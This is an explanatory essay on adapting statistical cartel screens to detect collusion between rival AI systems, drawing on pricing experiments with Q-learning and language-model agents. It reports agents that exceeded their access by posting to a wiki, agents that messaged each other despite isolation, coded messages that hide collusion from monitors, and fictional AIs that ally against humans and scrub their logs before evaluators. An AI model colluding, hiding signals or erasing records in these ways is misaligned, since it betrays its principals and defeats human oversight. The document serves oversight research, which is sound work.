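# Statistical tests for collusion between rival AI systems

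## What collusion screens are and what record they would read

A collusion screen is a statistical test that searches prices, bids or other recorded moves for patterns that honest rivals would rarely produce. Competition authorities, which enforce the law against cartels, use screens to decide which markets to investigate. A screen can flag suspicious behaviour but cannot prove collusion. The idea is more than fifty years old, but according to *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof, 2022), authorities have made meaningful use of it only in the last decade or so. In a 2016 survey of 27 authorities, 15 reported doing some screening.

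The same tests might help a different kind of overseer. Suppose two rival states, companies or political factions each rely on an AI system to oppose the other. Each rival is a principal, the party whose interests its system should serve. Each system may hold back in return for the other doing the same, so neither principal's system opposes the other side as hard as it could. Collusion here means coordination between the systems that benefits them, or a goal they share, and harms their principals.

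So far this has happened only in fiction. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, an American AI and its Chinese rival both pursue goals their makers never intended, and they agree to support each other against the humans. The peace deal the two governments eventually sign is really a compromise between the machines. Before the deal, each AI urges its own military to arm against the other, so a test for restraint alone would have missed the collusion.

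AI agents have already coordinated through channels that nobody planned. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, collusion.wiki, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, yet they found a way to post on an old German-language wiki and shared answers to their tasks there. In a separate incident, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. In each case the agents all worked for one company, so coordinating did not mean betraying their principal to a rival. No published trial appears to have run a collusion screen on AI systems that serve hostile states or factions, so any conclusion about such contests drawn from markets is an inference.

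### Why overseers would study moves as well as messages

Reading the messages between two AI systems is not enough to detect collusion, as Denamganaï (2026) explains in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*. Two sellers might agree that a message beginning with the letter S means "hold your price", while everyone else sees an ordinary remark about the market. If the code is secure, a monitor that reads only the messages cannot beat chance, so the evidence has to come from what the recipient does next. Rewording every message before delivery destroys a code that depends on wording, but it preserves any information carried by the choice of what to say. Forbidding messages may also fail, because agents whose rewards already align may need no code. In Denamganaï's simulated markets, a monitor that read only the speaker's messages reported no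 collusion in any of the 50, although 40 contained some form of it.

Even if messages were banned, rival systems could still signal through their moves, because each system has to see the other's moves to oppose it. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, describe a case from Alberta's wholesale electricity market, where firms submit anonymous bids. In 2013 the market's surveillance body raised the concern that firms were "tagging" their bids with price patterns that revealed who had sent them. Machine-learning software could identify the bidder with an average accuracy of 86%. After the surveillance body published its concerns, the firms appeared to randomise the decimals in their bids, and the accuracy dropped, but it returned to 82% within three months.

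Another advantage of a screen on moves is that it does not have to decode anything. If collusion changes how hard the systems press, or when, that change appears in the record whether the systems agreed on it through a code, through their moves or without any exchange.

### From suspicion to verification

*Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) describes screening as the first of three stages. Screening is a low-effort search for places that merit a closer look. Verification is slow and needs a lot of data, because the investigator controls for costs, demand and anything else that could explain the behaviour, and tries to exclude competition as the explanation. Prosecution has to persuade a court, and American courts typically want some evidence of actual coordination in addition to economic evidence. For example, in South Africa's cement cartel case, screening gave the authority grounds for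 a surprise search, the search led firms to confess in return for leniency, and convictions followed.

For AI systems, verification would probably mean opening their internal logs and replaying recorded situations to see how they respond. Denamganaï's method replays an agent's logged prompt with the message reworded, then compares the agent's reaction with that of a fresh copy of the same model that does not know the code. A rival state will not grant the access this requires on suspicion alone, but a screen could provide a reason to request it.

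Screens are either structural or behavioural. A structural screen looks for conditions that favour collusion, such as few firms, identical products and stable demand. Harrington and Imhof think poorly of this approach because probably only a small fraction of the markets that meet all such conditions contain a cartel. The objection seems even stronger for AI contests, since a great many honest rivalries between states would have two players, endless repetition and moves that each side can watch. A behavioural screen looks at what the players did, and Harrington and Imhof sort what it looks for into markers, structural breaks and anomalies.

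A marker is a pattern that is more common under collusion than under competition. The standard example is unusually steady prices. Competing firms adjust their prices whenever costs change, but cartel members must first agree on a new price. This is why the urethane cartel's prices barely changed while its input costs varied widely.

A structural break is an abrupt change in the process that generates the data, and it may mark when a cartel formed, collapsed or was interrupted. Mexico's largest public health provider paid high, stable prices for insulin in one tender after another while its suppliers colluded. When the collusion stopped, the price suddenly fell and began to vary, and a simple plot of the prices was enough to show the change.

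An anomaly is a pattern that competition does not explain, even if no one yet knows what does. Some American dairies bid less to supply milk to school districts far from their plants than to districts nearby, although the longer deliveries cost them more. They turned out to be colluding near their plants and competing further away.

### The patrol example and the two kinds of error

In an invented example, one state delegates its naval patrols to an AI system, A, and its rival across the sea delegates its own to another, B. Every day for 200 days, each system chooses a patrol intensity from 0 (all ships in port) to 100 (all ships at sea). Under honest play, each system's choices have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, so they fall between 48 and 72 on about two days in three.

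A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the tester keeps unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. For a screen, the null hypothesis is honest rivalry. Suppose the overseers flag A whenever its average over the 200 days falls below 58.6. If one day's choice has no bearing on the next, chance alone typically moves that average by about 0.85 (12 divided by the square root of 200), and an honest system would be flagged in about 5% of such periods. This 5% is the false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that a test flags. Power is the share of collusive cases that it flags. If A and B conspired to let their averages fall to 57, this test would flag A about 97% of the time. If they let their averages fall only to 59, it would flag A about 32% of the time.

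Overseers can reduce the false-positive rate by lowering the threshold, but the test then loses power. The share of flagged systems that are actually guilty also depends on how common collusion is.

According to Harrington, rejecting the null hypothesis implies only that the behaviour does not fit the class of competitive models the tester wrote down, so it does not establish collusion. A fuel shortage, for example, could bring A's average down to 57 without any coordination with B. Careful tests therefore work on residuals. The auditor builds a model that predicts each move from public information, and the residual is the actual move minus the prediction. In the patrol example, if the model expects an intensity of 52 on a stormy day and A chooses 47, the residual is −5. Harrington describes how the economists Bajari and Ye used this method on bids for highway-repair contracts in Minnesota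 and the Dakotas. They predicted each firm's bid from factors such as its distance to the job, how busy it was and how close its rivals were, and then examined the residuals.

A test must also be able to fail to reject its null hypothesis. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested the wiki agents' logs for coordination by taking pairs of edits made close together on one page and counting how many came from different agents. The first run gave a highly significant result, but it was worthless because the program had already discarded every pair by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and no reshuffling of the names could have matched that. The corrected test suggested the opposite pattern, with single agents editing in bursts.

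### What carries over from markets to contests

Most of the vocabulary of cartel screening has a fairly natural counterpart in a contest between AI systems.

| In a market | In a contest | In the patrol example |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | AI system | A or B |
| Bid or price | Strength of a move | Patrol intensity |
| Cost | Situation that each side faces | Weather, fuel, ships under repair |
| Buyer who overpays | Principals who get less opposition than they asked for | The two states |
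| Collusion raises prices | Collusion usually lowers effort | Averages drift below 60 |

As the last row shows, a cartel pushes its prices up, while AI systems that go easy on each other push their efforts down. Any statistic that compares the spread of prices with their average therefore needs rethinking before it is applied to the efforts of AI systems.

A larger difference, which the buyer's row does not show, is who the collusion harms. When firms rig bids, their owners profit and an outsider pays, whereas when A and B collude, each betrays the side it works for. This helps an overseer in one respect, because the party with the strongest motive to look for collusion also runs the machine and can open its logs. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, has a similar motive for developing screens, since it buys from suppliers who have cheated it before.

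A contest also differs from a market in having no common price. Bids for one contract are sums of money and can be ranked, but an intensity of 60 from a navy of ten ships is not equivalent to 60 from a navy of forty, and nobody can say how many patrols equal one cyber-attack. Benchmarks are scarce too. An authority that suspects one town's petrol stations can compare them with those in similar towns, but two hostile states share only one border. Borrowing a standard from elsewhere is risky even within procurement. Nazzini and Henderson cite work on Swiss and Japanese tenders in which honest Japanese bids looked much like collusive Swiss ones, probably because Japanese firms had more information about the expected cost.

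Both principals may also want restraint. Buyers don't want to pay more, so collusion that raises prices clearly harms them. But two governments may each prefer a quiet sea, and a system that patrols gently for that reason is doing its job. The overseer therefore can't treat a low average as evidence of collusion without knowing what each side ordered. I think this is the hardest part of the translation, because the orders are often vague, secret or both.

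### Explicit collusion, tacit coordination and common cause

Even when two rivals' moves are correlated in a way that serves neither principal, the correlation can have more than one cause. *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note by the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that correlated prices may reflect collusion, tacit collusion or coincidence. Correlated moves by A and B would be ambiguous in the same way.

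In explicit collusion, the systems communicate and settle on a plan, whether in plain words, in code or through tagged moves. Tacit coordination is mutual restraint that arises from repeated interaction, without communication or agreement. For example, each system may notice that a heavy patrol brings a heavy reply the next day, and both ease off. Most jurisdictions punish only the explicit kind, although Harrington concedes that economists find the boundary unclear. Both kinds harm a state that wanted its rival under pressure, but the distinction matters for the remedy because closing a secret channel ends only the explicit kind.

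A common cause can make both systems act alike without any coordination. One storm can keep both fleets in port, or news of peace talks can lead both systems to soften on the same morning. Unlike human rivals, A and B may also run on the same base model, the trained model on which developers build several separate systems. They may then react alike to the same news because they are near-copies.

Researchers who test detectors on AI agents have started to include innocent behaviour that looks like collusion in their trials. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses: nobody colludes, or some group colludes from some round onwards. Its honest cases include agents that coordinate innocently in a private channel, agents that refuse an instruction to collude, and groups whose costs openly push them towards the suspicious choice. A screen for rival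 systems would need testing on similar honest cases, including rivals that face the same weather and rivals that share a base model.

### What the record must hold

All these tests use a joint action record, which is a time-stamped log of both sides' moves, together with the public information each system had when it moved. Public procurement is a guide to what this record should contain. The OECD reproduces a list of fields for an ideal tender database, including a unique identifier for every bidder, the exact time of each bid, and the losing bids as well as the winning one. Many real databases lack some of these fields, and some national platforms record only the winners.

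Carried over to the patrols, the list would run roughly as follows.

- Every move by both systems, including the days on which a system chose to do nothing, which correspond to the losing bids.
- The time of each move, and whether the systems moved simultaneously or in turn. If B chooses after seeing A's patrol, a match between them may be an ordinary reply. If both commit at dawn, it needs another explanation.
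- The public information available at that moment, such as weather and announcements, without which nobody can compute a residual.
- Each side's standing orders, so that an auditor can tell obedience from slackness.
- The model version and base model behind each system. A software update on day 100 could produce a structural break that has nothing to do with the rival.

The log also has to record moves as often as the systems make them. Nazzini and Henderson report two surveys of Bol.com, a Dutch online shop. Researchers recorded an average of 28 price changes per product per day when they checked about every two hours, and 292 when they checked about every half hour. The surveys covered different products and months, so the frequency of checking may not explain the whole gap, but a daily snapshot would have missed most of the changes. One record a day is enough in the patrol example only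 because A and B choose once a day.

Clerical errors can do as much damage as missing data. Murtuza's program at first failed to match any of 5,217 page deletions to the edits around them, because the page names were written differently in two files. After a fix, it matched 3,969. A separate error discarded valid time stamps without warning. Both kinds of error could easily occur with logs from two hostile navies that use different formats and time zones.

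### Who could hold it

Each state normally sees the full logs of its own system but only the outward moves of the other. A's government can therefore run some tests on its own, such as checking whether A's patrols have become unusually steady or have dropped below what it ordered. To test whether the two systems' residuals move together, it also needs data on B's moves and circumstances, which its radar and satellites provide late and with errors. Random measurement errors tend to weaken a correlation, so the test could miss a real link between the systems.

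Competition authorities have had a milder form of the same problem. In 2017 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority released a screening tool that each public buyer ran on its own tenders. No copy of the tool could draw on other buyers' tenders, and the authority withdrew it in January 2020, partly because there was no central dataset. The investigators of the wiki incident could read what the agents posted but not the agents' written reasoning, which stayed inside OpenAI.

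A neutral body could hold both logs, as inspectors hold data under an arms-control treaty. But the states would have good reason to refuse, since a log of the information A had each morning also reveals what its sensors can detect. Instead, each state could compute its own system's residuals by an agreed method and hand over only those. This would keep the logs secret, but each state would have to trust figures that its enemy prepared.

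Whoever keeps the record must also keep it out of the systems' reach. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional scenario from 2026 that replays the events of *AI 2027* under changed assumptions, an American AI secretly allies itself with a Chinese one and scrubs its own behavioural logs before government evaluators examine them. The evaluators get an ambiguous result. This weakness is an ordinary one, because AI systems that handle a state's cybersecurity may well have access to the files that an auditor would later read.

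## What coordinating AI agents leave in their records

Designing a screen requires some idea of how collusion changes a record. For AI agents, nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets in which programs set prices for rival sellers. Four of the studies below use almost the same small market, so their numbers are easy to compare. In that market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each picks its price every period without knowing what the other will pick. If each firm charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. Colluding firms want to get close to 1.92, but each can earn more for a while by undercutting the other.

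### Early evidence from Q-learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two copies of a Q-learning program into this market. Q-learning is a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face (here, the two prices charged last period) and a column for every price it can choose. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the cell it just used, based on the profit it earned and the situation it reached. At first it chooses prices at random, then gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 cells. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude.

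The researchers measured the outcome with a profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. The average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings.

High profits alone do not show what keeps prices up, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its own strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program was worse off for having cut its price. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the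 programs' decisions, Δ fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was holding prices up.

At mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. A patrol system that moves once a day would need more than 2,300 years to make that many moves.

### Language models reach high prices much sooner

Large language models are already trained, so they can skip most of this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let pairs of agents built on GPT-4 play the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The researchers compared two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version told the agent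 not to do anything that undermines profitability, and the other reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

Both wordings produced prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the reminder about undercutting and were clearly higher, sometimes above 1.92, with the warning about profitability. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers repeated the profitability warning with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and prices averaged 1.79. A small change in the wording of an order can therefore change the level that a screen measures. A navy that tells its system to avoid needless costs might get less aggressive patrols even if that system has no contact with its rival.

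Fish and colleagues also tested auctions, which resemble contests more closely because colluding bidders hold back. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Under full competition, they would bid its whole value and earn nothing. Agents reminded that low bids leave more profit earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

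Most of these experiments pair similar agents, but rival systems are seldom alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the differences between agents built on an open DeepSeek model. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. They counted the agents as settled once their prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row.

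| Agents | Average price | Above competitive price | Periods until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
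| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |

The short-sighted pair, which competed fully, settled sooner than the patient pair that colluded. How quickly two agents settle is therefore a poor sign of collusion, at least between similar agents.

Unequal data weakens collusion because a seller who cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. Keppo and colleagues derive how patient a seller must be to resist cheating. Let D be its profit in the period when it cheats, C its profit while both collude and N its profit under competition, and let ρ be the chance that the rival notices. Collusion lasts only if the weight the seller puts on the next period's profit, compared with this period's, is at least

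(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

Suppose D is 20, C is 15 and N is 10. If the rival always notices, the seller must value next period's profit at least 50% as much as today's. If the rival notices only one time in five, the seller must value it at least 83% as much.

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not protect buyers. In a typical run, the larger model kept a fairly steady price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. Over the first 344 periods, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times.

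The results also depended on which model the researchers used. With GPT-5-mini, in five runs per combination, prices were still 42% above the competitive level when the agents had unequal data, compared with 57% for two patient agents with equal data. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged only 1.05, far below the 1.47 that theory predicts for honest rivals. A screen that used 1.47 as its benchmark would have missed a pair that colluded to raise its price from 1.05 to 1.40. Test runs with honest copies of the same model would be a safer benchmark than theory.

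### Steady prices and similar prices

Steady prices are the standard marker of a human cartel, but the evidence from AI agents is mixed. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, both programs ended up charging constant prices in 64% of sessions. In most of the others, prices repeated every two periods. In one typical run by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents settled on prices near 1.80, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.005. In a typical run with one patient and one short-sighted agent, prices were much closer to the competitive level, yet the standard deviations were smaller, at 0.007 and 0.004. A screen based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, would have flagged the pair with the more competitive prices.

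The agents in those markets had little reason to change their prices, because costs and demand stayed fixed. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, let demand switch at random between low and high, and showed two Q-learning programs the current state before they chose their prices. The monopoly price was 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. In 48% of sessions with patient programs, both charged a constant price regardless of demand. That price averaged 2.64 and earned them 81% of the monopoly profit. When the programs explored for longer before settling, this share of sessions rose to 88%.

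Constant prices are hard to interpret because very impatient programs also held their prices constant, but close to the competitive level. The competitive price in this market equals cost, and the demand shocks did not change cost, so an honest seller would have had no reason to change its price either. A constant price is suspicious only when something has changed that would have led an honest seller to change its price, as when the urethane cartel's costs changed.

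The constant prices also depended on the programs' memory. The original programs stored last period's prices but not last period's demand, so they could not distinguish a response to high demand from an attempt to cheat. When Ye added last period's demand to their memory, simple constant pricing fell to 2.3% of sessions, and most pairs charged more when demand was high. Modern agents with long memories may therefore collude without holding their prices constant.

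Prices can also become more alike across sellers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models, over 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, which put the competitive price at $90. The sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten. When they could, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and grew more alike as the session went on. In the other sessions, sellers did not ask for more than $90 after the tenth round.

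Sale prices showed much less evidence of coordination. They averaged $90.52 when sellers could exchange messages and $87.71 when they couldn't, and the margins of error overlapped. Sellers who could exchange messages earned less in total, though that difference was also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues could see the coordination in the asking prices because their record included offers that nobody accepted.

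### Punishment that rarely appears in the record

A cartel lasts if its members expect punishment for cheating. But if the threat works, nobody cheats, and the record contains no punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gets around this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing the rival's next moves in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws as far as possible, so any difference comes from the cut.

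In this market, a seller that maximizes only its current profit will lower its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for every 1 that its rival takes off. Tran and Yu therefore count a reply to a price cut as punishment only if it is larger than this and the original cut leaves the cheater no better off.

The researchers trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that earn more. Some models trained against a rival that always copied their last price. These models learned that cutting their price would reduce their later earnings, so they kept prices high. Others trained against a rival that often undercut them, and many of these learned to match its price. The researchers then paired each model with a copy of itself.

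Pairs of models trained against the copier and pairs trained against the undercutter both settled at a price of about 2, twice the cost, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced a 10% price cut, the models trained against the copier did not react, so cheating would have been profitable. In the main run, the models trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full, and the cheater lost money. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutter punished cheating enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Ordinary prices would not have distinguished the two kinds of pair, because both charged the same constant price almost all the time.

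A common shortcut is to check whether a seller's price follows its rival's previous price, but ordinary competition can also produce this correlation. Fish and colleagues found it in their GPT-4 runs. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, an agent's price fell by about 0.10 for every 1 its rival had cut in the previous period, which they read as consistent with reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu found a link of 0.21 in an agent that was told to care only about the current period and so had no reason to punish its rival.

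Conversely, an agent may be ready to punish without ever having colluded. GPT-5.2 matched a forced price cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

An agent's written plans are not a reliable substitute for a record of its actions. When Fish and colleagues replaced agents' notes with sentences about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so an agent's notes can influence its actions. But in tests by Tran and Yu, several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation and never retaliated.

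### Strategy or poor learning?

Economists disagree about whether the high prices in Q-learning experiments come from strategy. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms restricted their output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such firms cannot punish rivals, so Calvano and colleagues (2020) suspected that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

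den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, make a similar objection to the 2020 study. They examined a simpler version with only two prices, where they could work out which strategies really rewarded cooperation and punished cheating. The programs did not reliably learn those strategies, and many of the high prices arose without them. They also show that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut.

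Other critics think the experimental set-up produces the high prices. Den Boer and colleagues describe work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on programs that also estimate what they would have earned at prices they did not charge. This method, called synchronous learning because the program updates many estimates at once, led to competitive prices. Den Boer and colleagues also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when programs left the environment they had trained in. If high prices require two programs to learn side by side for hundreds of thousands of periods, these results may be weak evidence about rivals that developers train separately.

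In defence of Calvano and colleagues, their programs were not making large mistakes. In about half of the sessions in their main experiment, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their possible profit. When one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both then dropped their prices below that level before raising them again, which would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

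The newer tests by Tran and Yu suggest that both sides are partly right. In the pricing market, their Q-learning programs answered each price cut with one 1.3 times as large, far more than ordinary competition would explain, and cheating lost money. In a simulated financial market, the same type of program looked collusive but was not. A cartel of traders would place smaller orders, because large orders move the price against them. The programs' trading went 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet they did not react when a rival traded harder. Programs that gave no weight to future periods held back even more. The programs had stopped placing large orders after some did badly by chance.

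A screen uses only outcomes, so it can flag independent learning as collusion. For example, a patrol system might stop sending out large patrols because a few early ones ran into storms. If its rival learned the same lesson, both records would show restraint, although neither system was responding to the other. An accusation of collusion would be false, and both governments would need to retrain their systems.

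### What should carry over to hostile sides

Judging from these markets, colluding systems should also hold back in a contest between hostile states. The competitive benchmark would not carry over, because it comes from costs and customer demand. An overseer could instead compare a system's moves with the moves the same model makes in simulated contests against an opponent known to be honest.

Outside markets, steady behaviour should count as a sign of collusion only when the agents fail to react to changing conditions. It would be odd for honest rivals A and B to keep their patrols at 50 through fuel shortages, new orders and the loss of ships. If nothing relevant has changed, a constant 50 is little evidence of collusion. Similarity between the two sides is much more specific to markets, because sellers of near-identical goods have to watch each other's prices, while a navy has no reason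 to match a rival of a different size.

Retaliation for cheating is probably the most useful trace and the easiest to misread. If A and B have a tacit truce and A doubles its patrols, B may double its own as punishment, but an honest B might do the same because it faces a greater threat. In the pricing market, researchers can calculate how strongly an honest seller would react. Here the overseer would have to estimate an honest agent's reaction from practice contests, and might have to provoke a reaction to get any data.

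How quickly language models settle on prices affects what a record can contain. In the DeepSeek experiments, two patient agents took an average of 195 periods to settle, including 100 periods at the end that only confirmed their prices had stayed close. At one move a day, they would have reached similar prices in a little over three months. A 200-day log that starts when the systems are first deployed might therefore capture the whole change from competitive to restrained pricing, while a log that starts a year later might show only restrained pricing and no break.

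Hostile sides would also differ from each other more than most of the agents in these experiments did. Each would see the other's moves imperfectly, and they might use different algorithms and plan over different horizons. All three conditions weakened collusion in the work by Keppo and colleagues. Tacit coordination between hostile sides may therefore be rarer or milder than experiments with identical agents suggest, unless both run on the same base model. A secret channel could partly make up for these conditions, since a system could use it to tell its rival what it had done.

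## Screens that measure the spread of moves

A spread screen looks for rivals whose moves vary less than they would under honest competition. It often needs only prices or bids, so an authority can run it on public data without alerting the firms. Spread is also easy to compute from a log of AI systems' moves, but the statistic that works best in markets can fail on such a log for an arithmetical reason.

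### Why cartels hold prices steady and losing bids close

*Screening Devices for Detecting Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, 2010) compares a cartel to a filter that weakens cost changes before they reach the price. Members have to agree on each new price, and they find it hard to get one another to reveal their true costs. A theoretical model cited in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) predicts that a cartel may also deliberately pass on only part of a cost change to hide its existence from customers.

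In a tender, firms submit sealed bids for a contract, and the lowest bid usually wins. Honest bids spread out because they reflect each firm's own costs, which differ. A cartel chooses the winner in advance, and its other members submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win. Cover bids take little effort because nobody has to work out what the job would really cost.

According to Imhof (2017), in *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, cartel members bid clearly above the chosen winner to make sure it gets the contract. They also keep their losing bids close together because none of them wants to look too expensive. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) report in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* that cartel members in the Swiss region of See-Gaster generally kept their cover bids at least 2–3% above the winner's.

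Collusion also narrows the range of bids, because a cartel raises the lowest bid but cannot raise the highest one much without alarming the buyer. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022) shows this for construction contracts in the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa, which set a maximum price for each contract. Before investigators stepped in, most bids were between 95% and 100% of that maximum. After the authority punished the cartel, they ranged from 80% to 100%.

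### Five statistics from two sets of bids

Suppose six firms bid for each of two road contracts. These invented bids are in thousands of francs.

| Rank | Rigged tender | Honest tender |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bid (wins) | 100 | 94 |
| Second | 106 | 97 |
| Third | 107 | 104 |
| Fourth | 108 | 109 |
| Fifth | 109 | 115 |
| Highest | 110 | 121 |

The average bid is 106.7 in both tenders, but the buyer pays 6,000 francs more in the rigged one. Five statistics describe how the bids are distributed.

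- The coefficient of variation, already used for prices over time, here covers all the bids in one tender.
- The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. In the rigged tender, the gap is 6 and the losing bids have a standard deviation of 1.58, which gives 3.8.
- The normalised distance divides the same gap by the average gap between neighbouring bids. The rigged bids span 10 in five steps, so the average gap is 2 and the normalised distance is 3.
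- Skewness measures how lopsided the bids are. It is negative when a few bids lie far below the rest.
- Kurtosis is high when most bids bunch together and one or two lie far away.

With n bids, a mean of b̄ and a standard deviation of s, the last two are

skewness = n / [(n − 1)(n − 2)] × Σ((b − b̄)/s)³

kurtosis = n(n + 1) / [(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)] × Σ((b − b̄)/s)⁴ − 3(n − 1)² / [(n − 2)(n − 3)]

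| Statistic | Rigged tender | Honest tender |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Relative distance | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Normalised distance | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Skewness | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Kurtosis | 3.1 | −1.4 |

Real cartels have produced similar figures. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, road builders rigged every public tender from January 1999 to March 2005. Wallimann and colleagues calculate an average coefficient of variation of 3.25% in those years and 9.51% afterwards. The average normalised distance fell from 2.93 to 1.02. Harrington and Imhof describe one rigged tender in which the winning bid was 36,800 francs below the next, while neighbouring losing bids were only 3,561 to 6,141 francs apart, giving a relative distance of 4.97. A single tender like this could be a coincidence, but suspicion grows if the pattern recurs and the firms take turns to win.

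### Perch, petrol and Swiss roads

The best-known evidence for the variance screen comes from several frozen fish suppliers who rigged their bids to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The scheme collapsed in 1988, after reports of an investigation. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues compared the price of frozen perch before and after the collapse.

| Frozen perch | Cartel years | After the collapse |
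|---|---|---|
| Average price per pound | $3.544 | $2.970 |
| Standard deviation of price | $0.078 | $0.283 |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| Coefficient of variation of cost | 0.158 | 0.224 |

The average price fell by only 16%, but its coefficient of variation more than quadrupled. Costs became more variable too, though not by nearly enough to explain this increase. Prices also began to follow costs more closely.

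Other cartels have given mixed results. Abrantes-Metz mentions that Italy's competition authority tested a screen on two known cartels, one in motor fuel and one in baby milk and personal care products. The screen would have picked out the right firms and regions in both. Huber and colleagues cite research on two cartels in food and feed ingredients, which found steadier prices for lysine but not for citric acid.

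Finding an unknown cartel is harder than recognising a known one. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues searched for collusion among 279 petrol stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, using prices from February 1996 to August 2002. The prices came from payment cards that companies give to employees who drive for work. A station had no recorded price on days when nobody used such a card there, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They looked for neighbouring stations whose prices were high on average and varied unusually little.

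They found no such cluster. The coefficient of variation for the most variable station was only about one and a half times that for the least variable, compared with a more than fourfold difference in the perch case. The most expensive stations were mostly on major roads with no close competitor.

The researchers admitted that either the stations were competing or the screen had failed to detect collusion. The screen compared stations with each other, so it could not have exposed a citywide cartel, although they thought such a cartel would be very costly to run. They also doubted that screening was a good use of an authority's resources. In the 1970s, a unit at the US Department of Justice had investigated identical bids for six years without uncovering a conspiracy.

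Screens later succeeded in Switzerland, where the competition commission decided in 2008 to develop its own so that it would depend less on informers. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz applied several of them to road-building tenders in the canton of St Gallen from 2004 to 2010, without knowing whether any firm had colluded. They found suspicious bidding in See-Gaster, one of the canton's eight regions. The commission opened an investigation into six firms in 2013, mainly because of this analysis. It added two more firms six months later, and in 2016 it imposed fines totalling more than 5 million francs.

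The investigation showed that the firms had met once or twice a month and circulated a table of upcoming contracts. Each firm put one star beside a contract it wanted and two beside a contract it wanted badly. The screen had missed two of the eight cartel members, one because it never bid in the canton's own tenders and the other because it bid too rarely. The screen led to punishment but came too late to end the collusion, which had stopped in June 2009 after the commission searched firms in another canton.

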